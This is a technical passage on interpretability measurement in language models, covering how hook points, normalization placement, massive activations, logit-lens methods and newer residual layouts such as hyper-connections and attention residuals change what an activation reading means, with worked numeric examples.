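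In most common decoders, the last entry in the list of hidden states seems to be taken after the final normalization, but this is not a rule. Hugging Face's Gemma 2 code applies that normalization and returns the result as `last_hidden_state`. Some programmers treat this as the same vector as the last entry in the list. In *perf*, a proposed change to a training library, ciaoyizhen calls the two functionally equivalent. However, Hugging Face warns in its documentation that they do not always match. A researcher can check a particular model and version by comparing the last entry with `last_hidden_state` and with the last layer's output, captured by a hook.

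The mistake can be large. Suppose the residual stream after the last layer is (30, 40), which has a length of 50, and the final normalization has gains of 2 and 0.5. After normalization the vector is (1.70, 0.57), with a length of about 1.8. If a graph of residual norm by layer used this vector as its last point, it would show a steep drop caused by the final normalization, not by any layer.

The same problem affects the logit lens, a method that applies the final normalization and the unembedding to intermediate layers to see what the model would predict from them. If the last entry is already normalized, the method normalizes it again. The second pass turns (1.70, 0.57) into (2.68, 0.22), so the first coordinate goes from 3 times the second to 12 times. With gains of 1, the second pass would change almost nothing, so a quick test on a toy model could easily miss the error.

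### One hook point with two values

Even the same model can give different readings at the same hook point, depending on how the software loads its weights. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, HookedTransformer rewrote the weights by default to make the model easier to analyze. TransformerBridge leaves them unchanged unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. The old hook names still work, so a researcher who changes only the loading command can get different readings from an otherwise identical script.

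One of these changes is folding, which moves the gain of a normalization step into the next weight matrix. If x̂ is the rescaled vector before the gain g, and W is the next matrix, then

W(g ⊙ x̂) = (W · diag(g)) x̂

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and diag(g) is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The library stores W · diag(g) as the new matrix and treats the gain as 1. The model's output stays the same, but the reading after normalization changes. With gains of 2 and 0.5, a reading of (1.70, 0.57) becomes (0.85, 1.13). Folding doesn't affect the residual stream itself.

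The library centres every matrix that writes to the residual stream, adjusting it so that the coordinates of each contribution average zero. For example, centring turns the vector (3, 1, 2), whose mean is 2, into (1, −1, 0). Centring doesn't change GPT-2's predictions, because GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean anyway. It would change what a model with RMSNorm computes, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm maps (3, 1, 2) to (1.39, 0.46, 0.93) but (1, −1, 0) to (1.22, −1.22, 0).

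HookedTransformer also centred the unembedding, which shifts all the logits at a given position by the same amount. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 would become 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities stay the same, but a paper that reports raw logits would give different values.

The raw and centred vectors are both legitimate measurands. Researchers can correct a raw reading to a centred one, much as a laboratory corrects a warm rod's length. Subtracting the mean from (3, 1, 2) gives (1, −1, 0), but they can't recover (3, 1, 2) from (1, −1, 0) alone, because centring removes the mean.

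The difference matters most when someone trains an instrument on one kind of activation and uses it on the other. Suppose an SAE trained on centred activations has a latent with encoder weights (1, 0, 0) and an offset of −2, and σ sets negative values to zero. For the same text and the same model prediction, the encoder computes 1 − 2 = −1 on the centred activation, so the latent is off, and 3 − 2 = 1 on the raw activation, so the latent is on.

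No single conversion factor can correct this, because each latent may be off by a different amount. On centred data, encoder weights of (2, 1, 1) always give the same result as (1, 0, 0), because adding a constant to every weight has no effect when the coordinates sum to zero. Training on centred data therefore doesn't determine which set the encoder learns. But on the raw activation (3, 1, 2), the first set gives 9 and the second gives 3. Someone who knows how the SAE was trained can easily fix this by subtracting the mean from each activation before applying the SAE, or by switching on the compatibility mode. The effect on a real model depends on how far its mean coordinate is from zero, which is easy to check.

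### What automatic tests can catch

When a user loads a model, nnterp automatically tests four things:

- Module outputs have the expected shapes.
- Attention probabilities sum to 1.
- Interventions affect the model's output.
- Skipping layers preserves causality, which in a decoder means that earlier tokens do not depend on later ones.

These tests are worth having. Dumas reports that they caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day. They also catch interventions that have no effect, a common and embarrassing failure that a researcher can mistake for evidence that a component doesn't matter. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness, and that seems right. The `post_attention_layernorm` modules of Llama and Gemma 2 would both pass, because each returns one vector of the expected size per token and editing that vector changes the output. Raw and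 centred activations would both pass too.

TransformerBridge has a different safeguard, a suite that Larson describes as comparing each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying Hugging Face model. This is a good way to find a damaged model, although it may miss rare differences. For example, TransformerBridge skips a step in the first OLMo models that limits the size of queries, keys and values. The TransformerLens project accepts this because the limit rarely takes effect. However, matching outputs do not validate the hook points, because mislabelling a site does not change the output, and neither does folding or, in a LayerNorm model, centring.

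nnterp's test of attention probabilities is more informative than a shape test because it checks a property that defines the quantity. Attention scores taken before the softmax would have the same shape but would not normally sum to 1. Researchers could write similar tests for other sites. In Llama, the stream after attention minus the stream before it should equal the attention output. In the earlier example, (3, 4) − (3, 3) = (0, 1), so the test passes. In Gemma 2 the difference is (0, 1.41) while the module's output is (0, 1), and the failure would alert the researcher to the extra normalization step. Averaging the coordinates of a residual stream vector would likewise give a strong hint as to whether the software had centred it.

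Tests of this kind establish where a vector sits in the computation, which its name alone does not, but they don't establish that two vectors play the same role. For example, `model.layers_output[5]`, the output of the sixth layer, would pass all of these tests in both GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, even though GPT-2 has 12 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32.

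## How does the placement of normalization change what a reading means?

The lengths of two residual stream vectors can be hard to compare even when the sites they come from are labelled correctly. Normalization discards a vector's length at some points in a model and resets it at others, and these points vary across architectures.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

GPT-2 and many other older models use LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give its formula:

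LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

Here μ is the mean of the d coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, g is the gain and b is a learned offset. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the offset. Ignoring the tiny constant ε, we can write its formula from earlier as

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / rms(x), where rms(x) = ‖x‖/√d

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm applied to a centred vector, plus an offset. LayerNorm therefore discards the mean and length of a vector, while RMSNorm discards only the length.

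With gains of 1, every output of RMSNorm lies on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the width of the model. The radius is 64 when the width is 4,096. Other gains stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, as *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) describes. A norm measured directly after RMSNorm therefore depends mostly on the gains and the width, which makes it a poor measure of anything about the text.

### Four placements

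In the table, x is the stream before a sublayer, y is the stream after it, f is the sublayer, and N is a normalization step.

| Placement | Update | Example | What controls the stream's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | y = N(x + f(x)) | Original transformer | N resets it after every sublayer |
| Pre-norm | y = x + f(N(x)) | Llama 3 | Nothing in the equation |
| Output-norm | y = x + N(f(x)) | OLMo 2 | The gains of N limit each addition |
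| Both sides | y = x + N₂(f(N₁(x))) | Gemma 2 and 3 | The gains of N₂ limit each addition |

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm. It keeps the stream at a steady size, but it can weaken the training signal that reaches the early layers of a deep network. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) attributes its replacement by pre-norm to instability at scale, and reports a modified version that trains reliably with more than 1,000 layers. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) presents another version that beat pre-norm in decoders of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but describes practical use of post-norm as limited. Researchers are still most likely to find post-norm in older models.

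In a post-norm model, each later normalization changes the size of an attention output's contribution to the stream. If the stream is (3, 3) and attention adds (0, 1), RMS normalization with gains of 1 turns the sum, (3, 4), into (0.85, 1.13), and attention's contribution becomes (0, 0.28). The MLP then adds its output and the model normalizes again, which changes the contribution once more. A researcher who reports the size of a contribution must therefore also state the layer at which they measured it.

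In pre-norm models, the attention module's output enters the residual stream unchanged and stays there, so "attention output" has one natural meaning. TransformerLens lists Mixtral, Apertus and the mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen3 among the models with this placement.

The OLMo developers moved from pre-norm to output-norm between versions of their model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this change, together with normalizing queries and keys, reduced a measure of sudden jumps in the training signal from 0.108 to 0.069. As in Gemma 2, "attention output" can now mean the vector before or after N.

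In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) group OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 as Peri-LN models because normalization surrounds the sublayer. They argue that OLMo 2's normalization of queries and keys does the same job as normalizing attention's input. Grouping the models seems reasonable for training, since the two designs performed about equally well in the paper's experiments. It is less suitable for measurement, because OLMo 2's MLPs and attention values still receive the stream at its original length.

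In OLMo 2, the length of the stream vector can change what an MLP computes. Many MLPs use SiLU, which turns the pair (1, −1) into (0.73, −0.27). If the input is ten times longer, SiLU turns (10, −10) into almost exactly (10, 0), which points in a different direction. Normalizing the MLP's output removes the difference in length but not the difference in direction. In attention, a token with a longer stream vector also has a longer value vector, so it can contribute more to other tokens than a token with the same attention weight and a shorter stream vector. The stream's length can therefore carry information that pre-norm sublayers would never receive.

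Models with other placements, including Apertus and Qwen3, also use query-key normalization. They rescale the queries and keys before comparing them, which, according to *OLMoE* (2024), prevents very large attention scores that can destabilize training. Suppose a model does this separately for each head, with 128 coordinates per head and gains of 1. Each query and key then has length √128, and the score q · k/√128 can't exceed 11.3. Query-key normalization doesn't set the length of the residual stream, but it gives each head two vectors that a researcher could call "the query", one before normalization and one after.

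### The size of an addition depends on the stream

Suppose one pre-norm model has a stream of (3, 4) and another has (300, 400). With gains of 1, RMSNorm maps both to (0.85, 1.13). A sublayer in each model then adds (1, 0). The first stream becomes (4, 4), which RMSNorm maps to (1, 1). The second becomes (301, 400), which RMSNorm still maps to (0.85, 1.13) to two decimal places. The sublayers' outputs were identical, but only the first noticeably changed what the next sublayer received.

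For a small addition a, the change in the normalized vector is approximately

N(x + a) − N(x) ≈ √d · a⊥/‖x‖

where a⊥ is the part of a perpendicular to x. In the example, a⊥ has length 0.8, so the formula gives a change of 0.23 for the short stream (the exact figure is 0.20) and 0.0023 for the long one. Only the perpendicular part counts, because normalization removes the rest. If the sublayer had added (3, 4) to the first stream, it would have doubled the stream's length without changing the normalized vector at all.

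Longer attention outputs in one model than in another are, alone, little evidence that attention does more in that model. The ratio of the output's length to the residual stream's length is more informative, and the angle between them also helps.

The same reasoning could solve the puzzle of 4 and 900. If the stream has length 20 in model A and 4,500 in model B, both projections are a fifth of the stream's length. Researchers would still have to choose between reporting this fraction and reporting the projection after RMSNorm. With gains of 1, RMSNorm multiplies the fraction by √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so a fifth becomes 9.1 in a model with 2,048 coordinates and 12.8 in one with 4,096. One reason to use these larger numbers is that the projection on a randomly chosen direction would then typically be about 1 in either model. But neither choice shows that the two directions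 represent the same feature. In OLMo 2, dividing by the length could also remove something that the next MLP uses.

### How the stream grows with depth

Kim and colleagues trained models that differed in normalization placement but were otherwise similar, at sizes of 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on 30 billion tokens, then measured the variance of the residual stream on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. In post-norm models, the variance stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. In pre-norm models, it rose about linearly with depth before training but exponentially afterwards. The growth was much more moderate in models that normalized both the input and the output of each sublayer.

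A simple calculation shows why. If N₂ gives every addition a variance of about β, and the additions are unrelated to the stream, then

Var(x_(l+1)) ≈ Var(x_l) + β

If the variance starts at 1 and β = 1, the variance after 64 sublayers is 65, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 8. If each sublayer instead multiplied the variance by 1.15, the variance would end near 7,700 and a typical coordinate would have a size of about 88. These figures are only illustrative, since the gains of N₂ are learned and β can differ between layers.

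Kim and colleagues also found that pre-norm models had more similar representations in successive layers after training, as the formula for small additions would predict. If the stream grows faster than the sublayers' outputs, later sublayers change its direction less. A high cosine similarity between neighbouring layers may therefore result from the stream's large norm, so it doesn't by itself show that the later sublayers compute little.

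The experiment isolates placement well, but it may exaggerate how fast the stream grows in a typical pre-norm model. Training failed for two of the five pre-norm runs at 400 million parameters and three of the five at 3.2 billion, so the other runs may also have been close to instability. But released pre-norm models can also show strong growth, such as the 130-fold rise in projections in Qwen3-8B-Base.

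Models with normalized outputs can have long stream vectors. In the clinical study, the typical difference between disease groups was far longer in Gemma 3 4B, which normalizes both sides, than in the pre-norm Qwen3-8B-Base. Placement affects how the vectors grow, but the gains of N₂ can be large, and training can produce very different scales.

### Massive activations

An average over coordinates can also hide massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest, usually at the first token or at punctuation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tracks them through Llama and Qwen models by recording the three largest coordinates of the residual stream after each sublayer.

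In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers adds the massive values, which remain in the stream until the MLP in layer 31 adds values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers. The sublayers in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to these coordinates. Just two or three MLPs can therefore produce a sudden rise, a long plateau and a sudden fall in a plot of the stream's length by layer.

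These values at the first position depend little on the text. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item there in turn, and at least 98 percent of the items produced massive activations in every model they tested. The coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, so normalization maps different tokens with massive activations to almost the same vector. The normalized vector therefore carries little information about the first token's meaning.

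Massive activations can distort comparisons that seem to be about the whole vector. The vectors (100, 3, 4) and (100, −4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, although their last two coordinates are perpendicular. Massive activations also affect the ratio suggested above. If a stream of length 20 gains one coordinate of 400, an unchanged projection of 4 falls from a fifth of the stream's length to a hundredth. Researchers can report the affected tokens separately, but should say how they identified them.

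Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time, to find out what causes massive activations. The table gives their results for normalization. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. A head has an attention sink if a single token in the first half of the text receives more than 30 percent of its attention on average.

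| Normalization | Largest activation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Both sides | 520 | 9.8 | 44.7% |
| Outputs, queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 10.0 | 61.0% |

The third design resembles OLMo 2. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. The largest activation was about 40 times smaller in the OLMo-like model than in the pre-norm one, but the two models predicted text almost equally well and had similar shares of attention heads with sinks. Earlier work had suggested that massive activations and attention sinks are linked. This experiment is strong evidence that a model can have sinks without massive activations, so activation size is a poor proxy for the presence of sinks.

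Training choices also contribute to these differences. With pre-norm throughout, the largest activation fell to 1,848 when the team doubled the amount of training text. It rose to 12,275 when they turned off weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It reached 38,470 when they trained the model to predict only tokens that had at least about 1,000 tokens before them, although perplexity was again 10.1. Two laboratories could use the same architecture and measurement site and get values that differ 20-fold because of their training recipes.

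### Reading predictions from inside the model

Normalization also complicates two popular methods that express internal vectors as logits. Direct logit attribution splits a final logit among the components that contributed to it. In a pre-norm model with RMSNorm, whose final stream r is a sum of components c₁, c₂ and so on, the logits are

W_U(g ⊙ r)/s = W_U(g ⊙ c₁)/s + W_U(g ⊙ c₂)/s + …

where s is the root mean square of r. If the researcher holds s at the value it had in the actual run, the parts add up exactly to the logits. But s depends on every component, so a part doesn't show how the logits would change without that component.

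If the logits of two tokens are the two coordinates of the normalized stream, then r = (3, 4) gives logits of 0.85 and 1.13. Direct logit attribution assigns the component (3, 0) a contribution of 0.85 to the first logit and 0 to the second. Removing the component changes the stream to (0, 4) and the logits to 0 and 1.41. The component was therefore lowering the second logit by 0.28, which the attribution does not show.

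Baroni and colleagues measured this effect in the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's attribution to the correct next token with the change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. On average, the two differed by 49 percent of the size of the actual change, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. This is a large error for a method that people often use to decide which heads matter. The error may be smaller for the difference between two tokens' logits, which researchers also report, because any error that shifts both logits equally cancels out.

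Some components act almost entirely through s. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but affect all the logits almost equally. Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0) and the unembedding ignores the third coordinate. The two logits are 1.04 and 1.39, which gives the second token a probability of 59 percent. If a neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate, the stream becomes longer, the logits shrink to 0.40 and 0.53, and the probability falls to 53 percent. Direct logit attribution gives this neuron a contribution of zero to both tokens, even though it changed their probabilities.

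In models that normalize sublayer outputs, the researcher must also account for the normalization within each layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares the sum of the heads' separate contributions with the correct total in OLMo 3, which normalizes outputs in the same way as OLMo 2. When the calculation skipped the output normalization, the sum was 3.05 times the correct total. Multiplying each contribution by the layer's gain and dividing it by the layer's root mean square brought the ratio to 0.9999. In Llama 3.1, the ratio was 1.0008 without this correction. Code written for Llama could therefore overstate attention's contribution in OLMo 3 threefold without producing an error message, but comparing the sum with the correct total would reveal the problem.

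Even the corrected calculation holds the normalization scale fixed, although removing a head changes that scale. Suppose two heads in an OLMo layer produce (3, 0) and (0, 4), so the layer adds (0.85, 1.13) to the residual stream. Without the first head, the layer adds (0, 1.41), so the second head contributes more. Interventions avoid this problem because the model recomputes the normalization. In the OLMo 3 study, the main result came from exchanging activations between runs, and it was identical with and without the correction.

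The second method is the logit lens, which dates from a 2020 blog post by a writer known as nostalgebraist. In symbols, it is

lens_l(x) = W_U N_final(x_l)

In the usual version, N_final divides x_l by its own root mean square. A stream of (3, 4) at a middle layer gives the same logits as (30, 40) at the end, so the lens shows equal confidence at both. If the researcher instead divides by the final layer's root mean square, which makes sense when adding up contributions, the middle layer's logits are ten times smaller and its predictions are much less confident. A claim like "the model is already 90 percent sure at layer 10" therefore depends on this choice.

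Massive activations cause another difficulty. They usually disappear before the model's final normalization, so training never fits that step to streams that contain them. At a middle layer, however, the lens applies the final normalization to streams that still contain them. Normalization makes tokens with massive activations look almost alike, so the lens should give nearly the same predictions for all of them.

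In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens to deal with differences between layers. It applies a learned linear map and offset to x_l before the final normalization. They trained a separate map and offset for each layer to match the model's final predictions. This can correct for a layer's scale and coordinates, and it generally gives better predictions than the plain logit lens. But each layer of each model needs its own trained lens, so if one model appears to reach its answer earlier than another, part of the difference may come from how well each lens was trained.

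### Models without normalization

One way to find out what normalization contributes is to remove it. Baroni and colleagues did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced σ, which LayerNorm computes afresh for every token, with a fixed average:

FakeLN(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ_avg + b

The step that replaces LayerNorm is linear apart from the offset, so it passes on the stream's length as well as its direction. Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models irreparably, so the team replaced them one at a time and briefly trained the model after each change. They also added a penalty for differences in σ between tokens.

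The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered collection of texts, their average loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best LayerNorm version's. The errors in direct logit attribution disappeared, as they must when the scale is constant. The confidence neurons lost their effect, which supports the view that they work through the scale.

Attribution patching, another common method, uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. Many people had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, but it was about as accurate in GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm, so other nonlinear parts of the model are probably responsible.

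Baroni and colleagues' conclusion that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling is too strong. Their models learned with LayerNorm before it was removed, so the experiment shows little about its role in training. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. On the unfiltered texts, the largest one had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, because it failed badly on a few sequences. Its median loss was only slightly worse than the original's. LayerNorm may therefore matter little for ordinary text but still prevent large errors on unusual inputs.

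Removing LayerNorm also changed quantities that researchers might want to measure. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's stream normally jumps from about 500 to 3,600 around the third layer. In the version without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. The penalty encouraged this, but the same change appeared in experiments without the penalty. The share of heads with a sink at the first token fell only from 55 to 45 percent. A model without LayerNorm is easier to analyze, but a stream length measured in it is not a good estimate of the length in the original model.

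The DynamicTanh model in Sun and colleagues' experiment is a different test because it never had normalization. It applies tanh(αx) to each coordinate, where α is a learned number. With α = 0.1, the stream (3, 4) becomes (0.29, 0.38), while (300, 400) becomes almost exactly (1, 1). RMSNorm would give both streams the same output. The DynamicTanh model reached a perplexity of 10.0, against 10.1 for pre-norm, which suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to predict text well without discarding length. A researcher who divides every stream by its length before comparing models would remove a difference that this model's sublayers can use.

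## What is the counterpart of a layer or residual stream in a different layout?

Models that normalize at different points can still share a layout in which attention and then an MLP add their outputs to a single residual stream. GPT-J and several of the largest open models of 2026 are laid out differently, so a familiar measurement site may have no counterpart in them, or several possible ones.

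### Parallel blocks have no midpoint

In Llama's sequential layer, attention turns the incoming stream x into a midpoint, u = x + Attn(N(x)), which the MLP then reads. GPT-J and Pythia run attention and the MLP side by side:

y = x + Attn(N(x)) + MLP(N(x))

Both designs have a stream y at the end of the layer, but only the sequential one has a u. In the earlier example, where x is (3, 3), the attention output is (0, 1) and all gains are 1, Llama's MLP receives (3, 4) normalized to (0.85, 1.13). A parallel model's MLP would receive (3, 3) normalized to (1, 1).

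A researcher could still add the attention output to x in the parallel model and get (3, 4), but no part of the model takes that sum as input. The sum of x and the MLP output would be an equally good candidate for the "middle", since neither sublayer comes first. The layout also affects interventions. In Llama, an edit to attention in layer 10 can change the output of that layer's MLP for the same token, while in GPT-J the first MLP it can affect is in layer 11.

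The ambiguous `attn.hook_out` entry in the TransformerLens guide does not exclude parallel blocks, which have no mid-layer stream. A script that requests this stream from a model with parallel blocks may therefore receive some other vector instead of an error.

### Several streams in place of one

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, give each token n residual streams. The state is a matrix X_l with n rows, one per stream, and d columns. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two large open models, gives the update as

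X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

A_l holds n read weights, which combine the streams into one vector for the sublayer F_l. C_l holds n write weights, which determine how much of the sublayer's output each stream receives. B_l is an n-by-n matrix that mixes the streams. The model computes all three partly from X_l, so they differ from token to token.

If two streams are (4, 0) and (0, 2), with read weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the sublayer reads (3, 0.5). If every entry of the mixing matrix B_l is 0.5, mixing turns both streams into (2, 1). If the sublayer's output is (1, 0) and the write weights are 1 and 0.5, the new streams are (3, 1) and (2.5, 1).

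The original design was unstable in large models. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that the combined effect of many mixing matrices in a 27-billion-parameter model could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the entries of each B_l to be non-negative and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1. Because the columns sum to 1, mixing moves content between streams without changing the total. If s_l is the sum of the streams, and c₁ to c_n are the write weights, then

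s_(l+1) = s_l + (c₁ + … + c_n) F_l(A_l X_l)

In the example, the sum increases by 1.5 times the sublayer's output, from (4, 2) to (5.5, 2). The sum therefore grows like an ordinary residual stream, except that each addition has its own multiplier. In DeepSeek-V4, which has four streams and write weights between 0 and 2, that multiplier can range from 0 to 8. The rule is slightly inexact there because the algorithm that builds B_l stops after 20 rounds and normalizes the rows last in each round, so the columns sum to 1 only approximately.

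A researcher who wants "the residual stream" of such a model has at least three choices:

| Measurand | Value before the update | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | (4, 0) | What does this row of the state contain? |
| Sum of the streams | (4, 2) | What have the sublayers added so far, after weighting? |
| Sublayer input, A_l X_l | (3, 0.5) | What can this sublayer use? |

A single stream is the weakest choice for comparing models. Renumbering the streams and rearranging their weights to match doesn't change the model's behavior, so stream 2 of one model has no natural counterpart in another. The streams also exchange a lot of information. When Xie and colleagues added the parts of hyper-connections one at a time, mixing between streams produced 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss.

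The sum is better for tracing each sublayer's contribution, but it can hide content that a sublayer reads. For example, the streams (4, 0) and (−4, 0) sum to zero, but a sublayer that reads them with weights 0.75 and 0.25 receives (2, 0). Without the mHC constraint, mixing can also change the sum, so it loses its simple interpretation.

For most comparisons with a model like Llama, the sublayer input is probably the best choice, since every sublayer in both models reads one vector of d numbers. But this input leaves out information that only later sublayers will read. Testing whether the model still holds certain information therefore requires the whole matrix, which has 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 numbers per token in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A probe trained on all of them has four times as many inputs as a probe on one stream, and might score higher for that reason alone.

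### Attention over earlier layers

Moonshot AI's Kimi Team removed the running total altogether. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the team describes a design in which each sublayer computes its own weighted average of everything that came before:

h_l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_(l−1)v_(l−1)

Here v₀ is the embedding, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the outputs of the earlier sublayers. Each sublayer has a learned vector w_l. The model takes the dot product of w_l with each normalized v_i, and a softmax turns the results into weights α that sum to 1.

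Suppose v₀ is (2, 0) and v₁ is (0, 4). With equal weights, the next sublayer's input is (1, 2). If that sublayer outputs (4, 4) and the one after it uses weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the later sublayer's input is (2.5, 3). The two inputs differ by (1.5, 1), whereas in an ordinary pre-norm model they would differ by the full output, (4, 4). The subtraction test for attention outputs would therefore fail here even if every hook were in the right place.

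Vector lengths also aren't directly comparable, because an ordinary residual stream adds up earlier outputs, while attention residuals take a weighted average of them. If the embedding and nine sublayer outputs are all (1, 0), the ordinary stream reaches (10, 0), but a sublayer with attention residuals receives (1, 0) whatever its weights are. RMSNorm removes this tenfold difference.

Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory in large models, so the team also built a block version. The team's 48-billion-parameter test model has 54 sublayers in nine blocks of six. Within a block, the model adds up the outputs as usual. Each sublayer then averages the embedding, the totals of the completed blocks and the current partial total. In the team's pseudocode, a layer returns a list of completed blocks and the partial total, so "the layer's output" is no longer one vector. A researcher who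 recorded only the partial total would see it restart with each new block, every three layers. The team's graph of output size by depth shows a repeating pattern of this kind, while the output of an otherwise similar model with ordinary residuals keeps growing.

Even the two sublayers of one layer may read quite different mixtures of earlier outputs. In a smaller test model, MLPs relied mostly on recent outputs, while attention sublayers drew more on distant ones. A report of "the input to layer 10" should therefore name the sublayer.

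### Models of 2026 that use these layouts

Some of the largest open models use these designs. Both DeepSeek-V4 models and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash use mHC with four streams, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Moonshot built its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on attention residuals (Kimi, 2026) and released the weights in July.

| Model | Residual layout | Layers that move information between tokens |
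|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | mHC, 4 streams | 61 attention |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | mHC, 4 streams | 43 attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | mHC, 4 streams | 34 recurrent, 11 attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated Residual, 4 streams | 36 recurrent, 12 attention |
| Kimi K3 | Attention residuals | 69 recurrent, 24 attention |

The Qwen entry is less certain than the others because it comes from a news article reposted by gmagazine. By that account, Qwen's design has four streams but no mixing step. Each stream would then be a plain running total with its own write weights, which would make a single stream easier to interpret than in mHC. But the design's read weights differ for each coordinate, so one number per stream no longer describes what a sublayer reads.

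Two models with the same named design can also differ in detail. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with attention residuals in blocks of eight sublayers. Its developers kept a learned gain in the normalization step before the depth weights, and they note that the gain can restore some of the influence of vector length that the step is meant to remove.

A model's family name is not enough to establish its layout. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes attention residuals as already part of the earlier Kimi Linear. But the released Kimi Linear checkpoint uses ordinary addition, as Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals*, and Moonshot trained the version with attention residuals separately as an experiment.

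### What a recurrent state holds

Most token-mixing layers in Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next are recurrent. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token. Linear attention replaces this growing store with a state of fixed size, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state from token to token. A simple version of linear attention is

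S_t = γS_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

S_t is the state after token t; k_t, v_t and q_t are that token's key, value and query; γ is a decay factor; and o_t is the output. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that each head's state in Kimi K3 is a 128-by-128 matrix. That is 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. Kimi K3's update is more elaborate, with separate decay for different channels and a step that partly overwrites old content.

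The state merges tokens that attention would keep separate. Suppose γ is 1 and two tokens have the same key, (1, 0), with values (1, 0) and (3, 0). They produce the same state as one token with that key and the value (4, 0), so the output for a query of (1, 0) is (4, 0). Ordinary attention would give the two tokens equal weight and output their average, (2, 0).

A recurrent layer and an attention layer can also compute the same output in different ways. An attention layer that puts all its weight on one token with the value (4, 0) would output (4, 0), just like the recurrent layer that merged two tokens. Researchers can compare the vectors that the two layers add to the rest of the model, but this gives them no basis for matching a matrix entry in one layer with an attention weight in the other.

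Attention weights have only a partial counterpart. A researcher can calculate the factor by which each earlier token's value contributes to o_t. In the example, this factor is 1 for each of the two tokens, so the factors sum to 2, and with other keys they could be negative. The 30 percent threshold for an attention sink assumes non-negative weights that sum to 1, so it does not directly apply to such a layer.

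TransformerLens' automatic checks have the same problem. They assume transformer-shaped hooks and weights, which state-space models lack, according to a code comment reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026). Adapters for such models can skip some or all of the checks.

### The MLP output when only some experts run

In a mixture-of-experts model, many small MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP in a layer, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, every layer has one shared expert that always runs and 384 others, of which six run. The layer's output is

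MLP(x) = E_shared(x) + g₁E₁(x) + … + g₆E₆(x)

where E₁ to E₆ are the selected experts and g₁ to g₆ are the router's weights. This combined vector is the natural counterpart of the MLP output in an ordinary model, because it is what the layer passes on. "The output of expert 7" is less clear, since it could mean E₇(x) or g₇E₇(x).

It is also unclear what to record when expert 7 doesn't run, because its contribution to the layer is then zero but its output doesn't exist. If the router used all 384 experts equally, each would run on about 1.6 percent of tokens. An expert whose contribution has a length of 10 whenever it runs would average 10 over those tokens and 0.16 over all tokens. Both averages are legitimate, but only the second depends on how often the expert runs.

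A researcher could force an unselected expert to run, but that is an intervention, and it shows how the expert behaves on an input for which the model wouldn't have used it. Even a small edit to x may cause the model to select a different expert, so the output can jump where an ordinary MLP's output would change smoothly.

Routing provides different kinds of evidence at different depths. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed function of the token's identity selects the experts, so the word "bank" goes to the same experts in a text about rivers and a text about money. The choice of expert can carry information about context only in later layers.

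### Matching layers by depth

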